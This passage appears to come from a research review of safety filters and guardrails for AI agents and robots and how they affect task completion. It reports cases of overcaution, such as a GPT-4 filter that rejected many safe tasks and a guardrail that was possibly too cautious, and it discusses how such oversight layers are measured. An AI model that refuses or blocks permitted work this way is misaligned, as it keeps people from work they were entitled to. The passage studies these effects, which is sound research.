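Adalat and colleagues compared 15 learning methods, running each setting three times for a million steps. The safety filters they tested remove forbidden actions before an agent chooses, so the agents never have to adapt to a refusal. Where ordinary filters were usable, agents earned more reward with contract-based filters than with ordinary ones. They came close to the reward of a filtered program that controlled all the agents centrally. Both kinds of filter keep the agents safe, so comparing safety rates would not have shown this difference.

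Reward is only a rough substitute for completion, though. In Pressure Plate, the holders also earn reward for approaching their plates, so a team can increase its reward before the runner reaches the goal. The paper presents the results as reward curves and doesn't report how many tasks were finished.

A language model can also be too cautious. Yin and colleagues placed a filter based on GPT-4 between the planner and the controller to inspect each planned step and end the task if a step seemed unsafe. The filter blocked some hazardous tasks but also rejected many safe ones. It caused these extra rejections, because the tasks were safe and the planner had no chance to revise its plan.

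Planners that do not adapt are the hardest cause to isolate. *OSGuard* rules out impossible tasks, because every task has a safe solution, and it largely rules out tasks beyond the agent's ability. But when the guardrail stopped a run after three refusals, the totals don't show whether the agent had made three unsafe proposals or the guardrail had rejected a safe one. The run that had succeeded without the guardrail suggests that the guardrail was too cautious, though the agent may have acted differently in the two runs. Someone would have to label the refused proposals by hand to settle this.

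A low recovery rate after refusals is not enough evidence that the planner fails to adapt, because the rate may also include requests that were impossible to fulfill, as it did for Sankar and colleagues' customer-service agents. A better test would include only requests with a known safe alternative that the filter accepts, and count how often the planner finds it.

### When a safety layer costs little or helps

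Several results seem to contradict the claim that safety layers reduce task completion. For example, RoboGuard scored perfectly on harmless tasks. The simplest explanation is that these tasks did not conflict with the safety rules. If the planner's usual way of doing a task is already safe, a correct filter passes every request and adds only checking time.

A safety layer can also raise completion by preventing accidents that would end the run. This happened in Borquez and Fisac's simulated car race, where the policy was already driving the car along the track and the filter kept it on the road long enough to get round. The filter would not have raised completion for a policy that left the car at the starting line.

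The safety layer may even add steps to the plan. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guardrail for household robots that uses a vision-language model to derive safety rules from the instruction. A rule might require the robot to turn off the stove within two steps of turning it on. If the robot's next action would break the rule, the guardrail inserts the missing step, then lets the robot resume its original plan. It can also insert a step that has to come first, such as taking a fork out of the microwave before the robot turns the microwave on.

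This is why such a guardrail can succeed where a filter that only stops the robot does not. On the long tasks in *SafeAgentBench*, the danger often comes from a step the planner left out, such as turning off the stove. A filter that checks planned steps one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them, and ending the task would still leave the stove on. The GPT-4 filter made almost no difference on these tasks.

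*RoboSafe* reports that its guardrail reduced the occurrence of risks by 36.8% compared with leading alternatives across three kinds of agent, while keeping task performance close to its original level. The paper also tests the guardrail on real robotic arms. But inserting a step preserves the task only if the rest of the plan still works afterwards. For example, turning off the stove too early would leave the potato raw. The guardrail therefore needs information about the task as well as the hazard, as did the filter that brought the hospital robot to its goal by a deadline.

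In Pressure Plate, the contract helps by preventing the holders from leaving their plates, which gives the runner a safe way to the goal. Adalat and colleagues point out that the number of actions a filter permits is therefore a poor measure of its usefulness. A filter may permit many useless actions but forbid the one the team needs. A stricter set of promises can also make it easier for agents to learn to work together.

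Improving the planner can raise safe completion without any safety layer. When Yin and colleagues gave ProgPrompt another agent's reasoning method, a list of available skills and a description of the scene, the share of long tasks it finished safely rose from 50% to 84%. Its success rate on ordinary safe tasks hardly changed (69% before, 70% after), and it was no more likely to refuse openly hazardous tasks or fail them on purpose (25% before, 23% after). The improvement was specific to tasks in which the agent had to remember a precaution while doing something useful, so a safety rate for the hazardous requests alone would not have shown it.
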